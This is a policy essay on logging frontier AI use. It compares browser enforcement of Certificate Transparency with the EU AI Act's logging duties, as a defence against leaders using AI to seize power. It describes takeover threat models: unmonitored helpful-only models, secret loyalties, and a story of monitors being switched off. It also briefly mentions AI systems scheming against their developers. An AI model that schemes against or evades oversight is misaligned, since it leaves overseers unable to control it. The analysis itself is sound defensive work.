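# Record-keeping laws and the refusal of unlogged frontier AI use

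## Why access to frontier AI would be logged, and why logging needs enforcement

An access log is a record of who used a computer system, when, and with what permissions. Hospitals keep such logs for patient files and banks keep them for customer accounts, so that someone can later find out who looked at what. AI policy researchers have proposed the same for the most capable AI models. A fuller log would also record what the user asked and what the model answered. The proposal is hardest to carry out for company leaders and government officials, who might use such models to take power and are also best placed to have a log switched off.

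Many laws contain a record-keeping mandate, a legal duty to create, keep or report certain records, but people may not obey it. Web browsers solved a version of this problem for the certificates that identify websites by refusing to load sites whose certificates nobody had publicly logged. Whether a law can produce a similar refusal of unlogged AI use remains an open question.

### What a log of AI use would hold

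A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term includes models that developers use internally but have not released. Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities from the US developer Anthropic, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Developers keep some models for internal use only. The AI commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), describes one such model at Anthropic that is somewhat more capable than the company's Mythos 5.

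Privileged access is the use of a model with fewer restrictions than ordinary customers have. According to Forethought's research report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, a developer's employees usually get "helpful-only" versions, which have few safety guardrails, some months before the public gets a more restricted version. The report also makes the fullest case for logging leaders' use of AI.

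A minimal access log records a name, a time, a model version and a set of permissions for each session. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a much broader record that also includes who approved a model for use, who waived a rule, and on what grounds. They imagine a bank whose chatbot has steered a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. A full trail would let investigators look up which version was answering customers that day, under what settings, and who had approved it, instead of searching through emails and configuration files. As the paper acknowledges, even a perfect trail gives only the order of events, and people still have to work out what caused what.

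Misuse of power is harder to detect in a log than a bad mortgage recommendation. A single request for a campaign plan, or for weak points in software, proves very little. Forethought points out that some misuse shows up only across many sessions, and that attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing, since defenders have to find a flaw before they can patch it. The report therefore recommends that reviewers read the log alongside the user's role and duties. A security engineer who asks a model to find holes in a ministry's network may have a contract to close them, but the same request from a chief executive's private account needs an explanation.

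Full transcripts are sensitive, and a company may not want to keep them or show them to anyone. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging redacted summaries that point to fuller records under tighter control. This is a sensible compromise for a bank, but it loses a lot when the users are leaders. A summary redacted enough to protect an executive's privacy may show when and for how long the executive used the model, but not why.

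### Why leaders as well as customers

People who seize power have always needed helpers, and helpers can refuse or talk. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, Davidson explains that a head of state who wants to remove the checks on the office needs justifications that supporters can rally behind, and has to work through officials with ethical standards of their own. Capable enough AI systems could do the officials' work with far less ethical resistance. Replacing the officials would also remove witnesses. A log of what someone asked the AI to do partly replaces the account those witnesses could have given.

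Forethought also argues that fewer people will probably have access to the best models over time. As models become better at hacking, weapons research and political strategy, developers will probably restrict those abilities, even among their own staff. As AI takes over AI research, fewer human researchers will need the best models for their work. The restrictions may not bind a chief executive, however, who could demand unrestricted and unmonitored access, arguing that monitoring slows work down or creates legal liability. Heads of state could make the same demand, citing national security. Employees would find it hard to stop either of them, and one person could end up directing a very large AI workforce that nobody else can observe.

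It therefore recommends that developers systematically log use and review it afterwards, in addition to having the model refuse some requests in real time. They should check internal use especially for attempts to bypass security or build in "secret loyalties", meaning hidden training that makes a model serve one person while appearing to serve everyone. They could limit access to versions without guardrails to interfaces that log and monitor each use, or require several people's permission. Security has to work against even the most senior insiders. If a developer does not share a powerful capability with trusted outsiders, it should at least share the logs and transcripts with several of them. Forethought's list of trusted actors includes the company's board, auditors, and politicians from more than one party.

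Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* also warns that, without checks inside a company, an individual or small group could use the company's internal AI for a coup. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who ranks AI companies just below authoritarian governments as a danger, as saying that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves." Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic's safety policy recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders up to and including the CEO. Another reason for logging is that AI systems might scheme against their developers. That is the main concern of *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, which calls on companies, at a minimum, to log all internal use of frontier models, analyse the logs and follow up on anything that looks wrong.

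The risk described here is hypothetical. None of these sources documents an attempted AI-enabled coup, and in April 2025 Forethought wrote that the danger depended on systems much more advanced than those available then. Estimates of its probability are guesses. Members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance of a CEO using AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming that humans keep control of AI. The case for logging leaders' AI use does not depend on the higher figure, only on the premise that the loss from a coup would be enormous and logging a small burden by comparison.

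A more practical objection is that a leader bent on taking power would abolish the log. Forethought concedes that this could happen with many of its proposals. It replies that many potential usurpers are opportunists, who would act only if the opportunity already existed, and that other powerful people will resist the removal of a safeguard that protects them. This seems right, but the second point holds only if those people find out that the log is being removed.

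### Tamper evidence and the entry nobody wrote

Engineers have a good answer to one way of cheating, which is to alter the log afterwards. A tamper-evident log has a structure that exposes later changes to its entries. The usual method is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, in effect a fingerprint, and changing a single letter of the text produces a quite different fingerprint. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also takes in the fingerprint of the entry before it:

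h(n) = H( entry n, position n, h(n−1) )

Here H is the hash function and h(n) is the fingerprint of the nth entry. If someone rewrites entry 40 in a log of 100 entries, its stored fingerprint no longer matches its text. If the forger then computes a new fingerprint for entry 40, entry 41 still contains the old one, and anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) built a small open-source tool on this principle and tried to cheat it by editing an entry, swapping two, deleting one or inserting a forged one. Verification caught all 2,000 attempts. The mathematics guarantees this, so the test mainly confirms that the software works. The more informative result is that recording an entry took about 22 microseconds, whereas a step such as running a model or fetching a document usually takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds. The added delay is therefore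 too small to justify doing without a chain.

Nakrani acknowledges that this protection has limits. Whoever controls the storage can alter entry 40 and recalculate every fingerprint after it, and the resulting chain will still pass verification. The remedy is to deposit the latest fingerprint regularly with an independent party, so that a rebuilt chain will not match the deposited copy. This matters for a company whose leader has ultimate authority over the people who run its servers.

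The other limit, that a hash chain cannot detect a session that was never recorded, has no such remedy. The entries before and after the missing session link together without a gap, so the check passes. Ojewale and colleagues say that verification shows the timeline is "complete relative to the stored log". Stronger cryptography does not help, because there is no entry for it to protect. An unlogged session may leave other traces, such as the computing power it used, but while these would probably reveal a very large job, they probably would not reveal a few weeks of conversation about political strategy.

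Large-scale unlogged use has already happened, apparently without anyone planning it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on traffic through the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on its models. A software flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the use went unlogged without anyone forging or deleting an entry. The models kept answering for eleven months, during which roughly 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

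### Refusal and penalty

A person or program that required a log before letting the model answer would have stopped those exchanges. Anyone or anything that must decide whether to accept something based on a record is called a relying party. For example, a car-hire clerk who checks a driving licence before handing over the keys is a relying party. A relying party that rejects whatever lacks the required record is called a refusing party.

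Refusal at the point of use blocks a use or transaction unless the record exists, just as a railway ticket barrier stays shut for a traveller without a ticket. An after-the-fact penalty is a fine or other sanction imposed after someone discovers a missing or false record. On many trams, for example, anyone can board, and an inspector fines passengers caught without a ticket.

Neither ticket barriers nor inspections backed by fines are better in every case. Barriers cost money, and a broken one strands people who have paid. Similarly, a rule that blocked every unlogged use of an AI model would stop legitimate work whenever the logging system failed. Tram operators can tolerate some free riders because each one costs them little and the fines make up for it. Relying on inspections and fines looks much worse when one missed offence could do irreversible harm, and worse still if the offender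 may end up in charge of the inspectors.

### The executive test case

In October 2025 the AI Futures Project published Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a story whose plot depends on a missing log. The head of a fictional AI company has a helpful-only model that nobody monitors and that keeps no record of conversations. He uses it to work out how to make the company's future models secretly loyal to him. The main obstacle is the automated monitoring of the development process, so he claims to be running a confidential investigation into spies, and a few submissive employees grant him the access he lacks. Monitors and logging systems then go down for long enough to make the models loyal to him. The story assumes that AI companies learn to give their models the goals they intend, that outsiders cannot reliably check those goals, and that one company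 has a commanding lead. Readers may doubt any of these assumptions, but the opening conversation doesn't depend on them. It requires only that the CEO has access to a model that keeps no log.

A simpler version of that conversation can test existing laws. A senior executive of a frontier developer uses an unreleased model for a private political project, and no log is kept. Nobody hacks anything, the project may be lawful, and the only problem so far is the missing log. Forethought notes that no sharp line separates some misuse of this kind from ordinary activities such as lobbying, so a law that applies only after visible harm would not yet apply here.

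Four questions bring out how a given law would deal with the case.

1. What must the record contain? A law might require a name and a time or the whole conversation, and its definitions might or might not reach a model that no customer has ever used.
2. Who notices when a record is missing? Outsiders see little of what happens inside a developer. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, still have to ask companies to disclose who has access to internal models and whether they log the interactions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) goes further and argues that assessing the risks of internal use takes access like an employee's.
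3. What happens at the moment of use? Either the model answers the executive without a log or it does not.
4. Who is exempt? An exception for internal research, or for national security, could take the executive or a government counterpart outside the law altogether.

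## How browsers made certificate logging binding

When a browser opens an encrypted connection to a website, it uses a certificate to verify that the server belongs to that site. The certificate is a file that ties a domain name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority, such as DigiCert or Let's Encrypt, checks that the applicant controls the domain and then signs the file. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of trusted authorities and accept certificates that trace back to one of them.

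This arrangement is weak because an authority on the list can usually issue a certificate for any website. In 2011, a widely trusted authority improperly issued a certificate for Google's domains, and attackers used the certificate to intercept the traffic of internet users in Iran, according to *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* by Stark, Sleevi and colleagues. Browser makers removed the authority from their lists, but domain owners still had no routine way to find such certificates.

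Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that domain owners can check for certificates they never requested. Three Google engineers published the design as an experimental standard, *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013). They planned from the start for browsers to eventually refuse any certificate missing from the logs, "effectively forcing" authorities to log every certificate they issued.

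### From certificate to receipt

The logging takes place before the site owner receives the certificate.

1. The owner asks an authority for a certificate, and the authority checks that the owner controls the domain.
2. The authority draws up a precertificate, which has the same contents as the final certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it.
3. The authority sends the precertificate to several logs.
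4. Each log immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp. This is a log receipt, a signed statement by a log that it has accepted an entry or promises to include it.
5. The authority copies the receipts into the final certificate, signs it and delivers it to the owner.

Transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency* explains that the precertificate is needed because the certificate has to contain the receipts, but a log cannot issue a receipt until it has something to record.

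The receipt commits the log to adding the entry within a fixed period, usually 24 hours. The designers could have required proof that the entry was already in the log, but authorities would then have had to wait for the log's next published version. With one version a day, a new site would have waited twelve hours on average for a certificate that authorities normally issue in seconds, according to Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023), a critical account by the security engineer Eric Rescorla. Much of his criticism concerns the designers' decision to give up some security for speed.

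### How outsiders check a log

Instead of a hash chain, certificate logs use a Merkle tree, which combines fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until a single fingerprint remains. This is the root, which the log operator signs and publishes. Laurie and colleagues give an example with seven certificates, d0 to d6, whose fingerprints are a, b, c, d, e, f and j:

g = H(a, b), h = H(c, d), i = H(e, f)

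k = H(g, h), l = H(i, j)

root = H(k, l)

To check whether d3 is in the log, an auditor computes its fingerprint, d, and asks the operator for only c, g and l. With these, the auditor can work out h, then k, then the root. If the result matches the signed root, d3 is in the tree, because no operator could feasibly invent values of c, g and l that would produce the signed root for a missing certificate. The number of fingerprints needed grows very slowly with the size of the log, and a log with a billion entries requires about thirty.

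The tree also exposes changes to old entries. When this log held only the first four certificates, its root was k. After the operator adds three more, anyone who kept a copy of k can ask for l, compute H(k, l) and confirm that the new version contains the old one unaltered. People who are shown different versions of the log can find out by comparing roots.

Like a hash chain, however, a Merkle tree cannot reveal a certificate that nobody submitted. Browsers deal with those certificates by insisting on receipts.

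### What the browser checks

Before loading a page, the browser checks that the certificate is in date, covers the right domain and leads back to a trusted authority. It then verifies the signature on each receipt against a stored list of recognised logs and counts the valid ones, without contacting the logs themselves.

Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* currently requires receipts from two different logs for certificates that last up to 180 days, and from three for longer ones. The receipts must come from at least two separate operators, and at least one must come from a log that Chrome has not retired. Apple's policy, set out in *Apple's Next CT Policy Update* (Wilson, 2021), requires the same numbers and also requires separate operators. Firefox requires essentially two receipts, according to Mozilla's announcement, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox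 on desktop platforms* (Keeler, 2025), and takes its list of logs from Google.

One receipt would not be enough because attackers can compromise a log. In 2020 intruders exploited a flaw in server-management software and gained access to the signing key of a DigiCert log, which they could have used to forge its receipts. Böck explains that every valid certificate still had a receipt from another log that the intruders had not compromised.

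### Enforcement in stages

Google began with a mild sanction. From 1 January 2015, Chrome required logging for extended-validation certificates, for which the authority also verifies the legal identity of the organisation behind the site. If such a certificate was unlogged, Chrome still loaded the page but didn't show the company's name in the address bar. From 1 June 2016, Chrome rejected new unlogged certificates from Symantec, according to Google's *Certificate Transparency*, an older edition of the browser's documentation. Symantec was one of the authorities that had previously issued improper certificates.

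The general rule covered every publicly trusted certificate issued after 30 April 2018. Google announced in *Certificate Transparency in Chrome* that it was allowing six months more than it had first planned. O'Brien (2018) warned all certificate authorities in *Certificate Transparency Enforcement in Google Chrome* that visitors to a non-compliant site would see a full-page error. Certificates issued before the deadline stayed valid, so existing sites did not suddenly stop working. Enforcement began with Chrome 68 on 24 July 2018.

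Apple followed, requiring logging for certificates issued after 15 October 2018 (DigiCert, 2018). Its rule applied to apps on its phones and computers as well as to Safari. Firefox did not enforce logging until version 135, in February 2025, and MDN's *Certificate Transparency* lists version 145 as the first to enforce it on Android. By then the change broke very little, and Keeler told site owners that anything working in Chrome and Safari should work in Firefox too.

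The staged approach appears to have prevented most of the disruption that Google feared. In 2018 Stark and colleagues found that more than 60% of encrypted web traffic already supported the system and that errors were rare, even when new requirements took effect. Most of them worked at Google and used Chrome's usage data, though hardly anyone else could have measured this. They also found that people who saw an error often clicked past it or opened the site in another browser. A warning that users can dismiss is weaker than an outright block, and a single strict browser would have lost some of its users to laxer ones.

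### A rule without a statute

No statute required browsers to refuse unlogged certificates, though some statutes order similar refusals, for medicines and securities trades for example. Under Google's policy, unlogged certificates "will simply fail to validate", but issuing one does not breach the company's rules. *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (agwa.name, 2025) points out that an authority may sell one to a customer who wants to keep a domain name out of public view and does not need the certificate to work in browsers. *Certificate Transparency Policies Diverge After Apple's Update* (Ristić, 2021) likewise notes that authorities have no technical obligation to log certificates, but that Chrome's market share leaves them little choice.

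Legislators have been slower than browsers to require logging. In October 2025 the German digital industry association Bitkom (2025) was still asking the EU to add a logging duty for "qualified" website certificates, a category that EU law regulates. It argued, among other things, that all major browsers already required logging.

EU law might weaken browsers' refusal to accept unlogged certificates, a refusal that legislators had no part in creating. Article 45 of the eIDAS regulation on electronic identification, as reproduced by Better Regulation, requires browser makers to recognise qualified certificates and forbids mandatory requirements for them beyond those it sets. If a court applied that ban to the browsers' logging rules, Google might have to let Chrome accept unlogged qualified certificates.

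### An unlogged certificate in use

Suppose an online shop installs a new 90-day certificate that is otherwise valid but is missing from the logs because of a fault at the certificate authority. Chrome requires two receipts and finds none, so it shows a full-page warning instead of the shop. Firefox also shows an error message, which readers can see on a public test site that transparency.dev points to. On Apple devices the connection fails. If the unlogged certificate belonged only to a server that supplied the payment script, the shop would appear as usual but customers might be unable to pay.

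By five past nine the shop is losing sales, though no regulator has opened a case and nobody has had to notice a gap in a log. The owner, who has done nothing wrong, loses money first and has good reason to complain to the certificate authority immediately, which puts pressure on the authority. Chromium's *Certificate Transparency*, the documentation for the open-source project behind Chrome, advises owners in this position to ask for a replacement certificate and suggests that they look for another authority if theirs does not support logging.

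A complaint does not always get a quick answer. A reader of agwa.name reported that a relative's business website, hosted by GoDaddy, set off security warnings in Safari. One of the receipts on its certificate, issued on 22 December 2025, came from a log that Apple did not recognise. The reader had great trouble finding anyone at GoDaddy who understood the problem.

### The Sabre failure

A refusal rule can also penalize people for a mistake by the log's operator. On 15 March 2023 the company Sectigo moved one of its logs, Sabre, to new software. Dufour (2023) had announced the move two days earlier on a public mailing list, in *Upcoming Sabre CT Log Maintenance Window (switch to Trillian)*. The move seemed to go well, but Sectigo had configured the new software with the signing key of a test log called Dodo. For about 20 hours Sabre issued receipts with the wrong signature, and browsers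 rejected them.

Authorities could have caught the error by checking the signatures, and then asked another log for a receipt, but many did not check. SSLMate's *Why Your Website Is Failing With ERR_CERTIFICATE_TRANSPARENCY_REQUIRED (March 2023 Edition)* (2023) examined about 164,000 precertificates that 35 authorities had submitted to Sabre during those hours. At least twelve authorities had put bad receipts into certificates without verifying them, while six had handled the problem correctly. SSLMate could not find enough evidence to classify the other seventeen. Those twelve had submitted 153,694 of the precertificates, including 83,024 from Microsoft and 42,363 from Amazon. The number of websites that failed was probably lower, since some certificates carried a spare receipt and still passed.

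Browsers refused the certificates immediately, but finding the cause took longer. One authority's incident report on Mozilla's bug tracker, Bugzilla (2023), shows that an employee raised the matter internally only on 28 March, twelve days after Sectigo had corrected the key. In the mailing-list thread that Dufour began, one participant complained that nobody had told the affected authorities why their certificates might be failing. The Chrome team replied that authorities are responsible for what they put in their certificates and should verify every receipt. That position is strict but defensible, because if browsers had started accepting bad signatures to spare the websites, an attacker could have forged receipts as well.

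The damage was also avoidable. Cloudflare, which hosts many websites, tests every certificate it obtains for its customers. If one lacks enough valid receipts, Cloudflare collects more from other logs and sends them alongside the certificate. Its customers' sites kept working, even though some of their certificates came from one of the careless authorities.

Logs and authorities have continued to make mistakes. *Sabre2025h1 MMD violations* (Katerbarg, 2025) reported that a successor to Sabre had missed its deadline for adding entries. In December 2025, agwa.name reported that 16 authorities were issuing certificates that some or all of the main browsers rejected, mostly because the authorities relied on logs that not every browser recognised yet. A week after the first public warning, only five had fixed their systems. An authority that breaks a browser maker's formal policy has to publish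 an incident report and answer questions about it. Issuing unlogged certificates breaks no such policy, so although browsers reject them, the authorities don't have to explain what went wrong, and the causes may never be made public.

### Exemptions and lapses

The rule applies only to authorities that browsers trust by default. A company can run a private authority, install it on its own computers and issue certificates that never appear in a public log. This is reasonable for an internal payroll site, which outsiders have no reason to visit. Companies can also switch off the check for chosen domains on machines they manage, even when the certificate comes from a public authority.

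The US government used this option. Some of its intranet sites had certificates from its own authority, which certain operating systems trusted by default, so Chrome's rule covered them. When enforcement began, a federal notice, *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements* (2018), warned of connection errors and told agencies to disable the check for the affected sites on government-issued equipment. There is no sign in the notice that anyone had something to hide, and Google had observed that government-run authorities were the most likely to be unprepared.

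Software that has gone too long without an update also accepts unlogged certificates. Google Chrome stops requiring receipts if its list of recognised logs is more than 70 days old. Apple devices stop after 60 days without confirming that they have the latest list, an Apple engineer told Tong (2026) in *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple’s CT Policy*. These limits let new logs come into service, because an outdated browser would not recognise their receipts and would otherwise block legitimate sites. Other browsers built on Chromium do not enforce logging unless their makers turn it on. The Chromium project urges those makers to consult Google first, since enforcement without reliable updates could do more harm than good.

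### Auditing the receipts

A receipt shows that a log has promised to publish a certificate, but the log may break that promise. Under the present rule, a dishonest authority that wanted to hide a certificate would need help from two logs run by different operators. Each would sign a receipt and then leave the certificate out of its tree. Browsers would accept the certificate, and the domain's owner would never see it. Educated Guesswork argues that in practice the receipts work as countersignatures from parties that browsers must trust, and that the elaborate tree adds little. When Firefox began enforcement, Keeler did not fundamentally disagree, and noted that the browser verifies the receipts but does not use the tree.

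A browser could ask the log for proof that it contains the certificate, but this would reveal to the log which site the user was visiting. In *Opt-in SCT Auditing*, Stark and Thompson (2020) designed a compromise for Chrome. The browsers of users who have agreed to share security data send Google a random sample of the receipts they encounter, and Google checks whether the logs contain the certificates. Chrome later extended a more private form of this check to users on its default security settings.

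Sampling works well against large attacks and badly against small ones. If each user who meets a hidden certificate has an independent chance p of reporting it, the chance that at least one of n users does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in a thousand, to take an illustrative value, an attack on 10,000 people is almost certain to be detected, while an attack on 100 people has about a 10% chance. Stark and Thompson acknowledge that an attacker could also target only users who have not opted in, or block the reports from leaving the victim's network. A carefully targeted attack may therefore go undetected, and in any case the victim accepts the certificate before anyone audits the receipt.

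Chrome originally required at least one receipt from a log that Google operated, so that users did not have to rely on outside logs alone. Auditing, which Google started in March 2021, allowed it to drop this requirement for certificates issued from 15 April 2022 (Ristić, 2022, *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy*). Users still depend on Google because it does the auditing.

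### Conditions for an effective refusal

Four conditions made the browsers' refusal work despite these gaps.

The browser checks for logging automatically, without human judgment, by verifying a few signatures on data it has already received. Website owners rarely have to do anything because a relatively small number of certificate authorities handle the logging for them. Stark and colleagues count this among the main reasons for the low error rate.

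The few browsers that refused unlogged certificates had a large share of the market. Chrome had more than two billion installations when the general rule took effect, so a certificate that failed in Chrome was nearly useless to an ordinary website. Apple decided a few months later to refuse unlogged certificates too, which removed much of their remaining use. If dozens of small browsers had divided the market, each would have risked losing its users by going first.

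The browser checks each certificate for proof of logging when a site presents it, so an authority can't get an unlogged certificate accepted by logging most of its others. An annual audit of authorities, by contrast, might overlook one hidden certificate among millions.

**Independence from the party being refused.** No certificate authority could order Google to disable the check in Chrome, and Google could risk angering any one of them, though it could not have defied them all. Rescorla describes the early stage as a game of chicken, since a browser that blocked a large part of the web would soon have lost its users, and Google had to win over most authorities before its threat became credible. The US government did not have this independence on its own computers. It both ran the authority and controlled the browser settings, and when the check got in the way, it told its agencies to turn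 the check off.

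## The EU AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that entered into force on 1 August 2024, imposes logging duties on both the providers and the deployers of "high-risk" AI systems. A provider develops an AI system and places it on the market or puts it into service, and a deployer uses the system under its own authority. If a bank buys a credit-scoring tool from a software company, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

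A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as those on medical devices and lifts. Or its intended use may fall within one of the areas in Annex III, which the law firm Arthur Cox lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Neither annex names general-purpose models, for which the Act has separate rules.

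### What the log has to show

The first logging duty is to design high-risk systems so that they "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's online edition of *Article 12*. The events must be relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the product after sale, or monitoring its day-to-day operation. The European Commission's *Recital 71*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that records make it possible to trace how a system has performed and check that it complies with the law.

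None of this expressly requires a record of who used the system. Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use. The log might show that a new version arrived on a Tuesday and that errors had doubled by Friday, which would let an inspector work out when the tool went wrong. Such a log could probably satisfy Article 12 without recording which manager ran the ranking or why.

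The Act sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance by comparing their faces, for example, with a database. Its logs must at least contain:

- the date and time at which each use started and ended
- the database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

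This list is the closest the Act comes to requiring an access log, but it doesn't require the log to identify the person who ordered a search, only the people who checked a match. If a search finds no match, the log must show when it took place and which database it used, but need not show whose face the operator was looking for.

### Who keeps the logs

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs their high-risk systems generate (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires.

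Both duties apply only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the bank uses its credit-scoring tool over the internet, the logs will usually be on the software company's servers, and that company must keep them. If the bank runs the tool on its own computers, the duty is more likely to be the bank's. If a contractor holds the logs, the provider and the deployer could each deny having control of them. The limit makes little difference to a frontier developer using its own system on its own servers, because the developer controls whatever logs exist.

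A more serious gap for such a developer is that none of the three articles expressly forbids switching logging off. Article 12 requires systems to be able to keep logs, and the other two require companies to retain the logs that are generated. A provider can close the gap for its customers by requiring logging in the instructions for use, which Article 26 obliges deployers to follow. A developer that uses its own system, however, writes those instructions itself. Regulators could argue that disabling the log defeats the purpose of Article 12, but the duties do not apply yet, so no court has had to decide.

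Six months is also a short time to detect the misuse that Forethought describes, which may become visible only across many sessions. If an executive consulted a model in January, the company could delete the logs in July as scheduled.

### Unfinished standards

The Act leaves the technical details to standards bodies. Once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system built to that standard meets the corresponding legal requirements. Standards could therefore determine much of what companies log.

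Two logging standards are in preparation. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 sets out common capabilities and an information model for recording events in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting prEN 18229-1, which relates that work to the AI Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international text had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. A catalogue entry for the European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives a publication date of 30 May 2027.

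The European draft confirms that these logs mainly record how the machine operates. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how a system was functioning, so that an authority or the provider can verify that it stayed within its intended purpose. Its examples of loggable events include changes in sensor readings, accuracy, computing load, security status and data quality. It also counts an expected change that doesn't occur as an event, so a log could show that a scheduled check never ran, provided that logging was running at the time.

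One clause could help with short retention. If a hazard that the provider has identified could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm. A seizure of power might well be irreversible, and the draft's definition of harm includes interference with fundamental rights. But the provider draws up the list of hazards, and it is unlikely to include a seizure of power by its own chief executive.

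### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

The logging duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for systems in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline.

The regulation's preamble gives two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise compliance. According to the preamble, keeping the original date would have raised costs unjustifiably. The Commission was also late with its guidelines on which systems are high-risk, which were due by 2 February 2026. It published only a draft, in May. According to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, this lag was a major reason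 the amendment passed so quickly, and more than 110 European businesses had helped lobby for a two-year pause.

Even some people who think the Act too strict criticize the delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In this view, the EU postponed the underlying problem without fixing it. Someone who wants more logging would object instead that Annex III systems have gained sixteen months without a duty to log. The EU's case for waiting is reasonable for complicated requirements, such as outside assessments by bodies that did not yet exist. It is weaker for logging, because a company does not need a European standard to record the time, the user and the model version.

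Some systems will have even longer to comply. A provider that has lawfully put one unit of a system into service before the new date can keep supplying the same type and model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Frontier developers replace their models often, so they would probably lose this exemption soon, although the regulation does not specify how large a change to an AI model must be to count as significant.

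### Fines

Breaches of the logging duties fall under Article 99(4) of the Act, which allows fines of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For smaller firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures.

National authorities enforce most of the high-risk rules. Under the 2026 amendment, however, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, is solely responsible for most systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises such a developer as a deployer, so it would usually regulate a frontier company's use of its own system.

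The AI Office can open an investigation if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. It may demand documents, inspect premises in the EU and question staff. It then sends the company its preliminary findings. If it still believes there was a breach, it adopts a decision that can include a fine and an order to comply within a reasonable period. A company that ignores such an order can face further penalties for each day of delay. The AI Office can also have a system withdrawn from the market. However, it needs grounds for suspicion before it can investigate, and no one is automatically alerted when a log entry is missing.

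The time limits make detection harder. The AI Office has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, but companies may delete many logs after six months. An investigator who arrives in the second year may be unable to tell whether a company deleted a log lawfully or never kept it. The AI Office can order a company to retain its data, but the relevant logs may already be gone.

### Where the Act orders refusal

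In a few places the Act does require someone to refuse a system. For example, the EU is setting up a database of high-risk systems, and if a public authority finds that a system it plans to use is not registered there, it must not use the system and must inform the provider or distributor. A city welfare office that had bought an unregistered tool for assessing benefit claims could not use it.

This resembles a browser's refusal of an unlogged certificate, since the check has a yes-or-no answer and comes before use. But the browser checks every certificate automatically, while an official at the welfare office has to look up the system, and the software will still start if the official skips the check or ignores the result.

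Importers and distributors have what can be called a gatekeeper duty, a third party's legal duty to withhold cooperation from someone who has not met a requirement. Article 23 requires an importer to check, among other things, that the provider has carried out the conformity assessment and drawn up the technical documentation. If the importer has good reason to think that the system does not conform to the Act, it must not place the system on the EU market until the provider has corrected the problem. Article 24 contains a similar rule for distributors. These businesses are independent of the provider, unlike the welfare office, which checks its own compliance. But they handle products on their way to customers, so a model that never leaves its developer has no importer or distributor.

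The Act comes closest to refusing individual uses in its rules on police searches of recorded images. When police use biometric identification to look for a particular suspect or convicted person, they must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. The request goes to a court or to an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and subject to judicial review. Police need no authorisation for the initial identification of a possible suspect based on verifiable facts linked to the offence. If authorisation is refused, they must stop the search immediately and delete the personal data connected with it. Because the request can follow the search, police may already have identified someone by the time authorisation is refused.

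All these refusals depend on registration, conformity or authorisation rather than on a log entry. The police must document each search in the case file, for example, but Article 26 does not require them to stop the search or delete its results if they fail to. Deployers must also suspend a system if they have reason to believe it presents a risk, but a gap in its log is not such a reason on its own.

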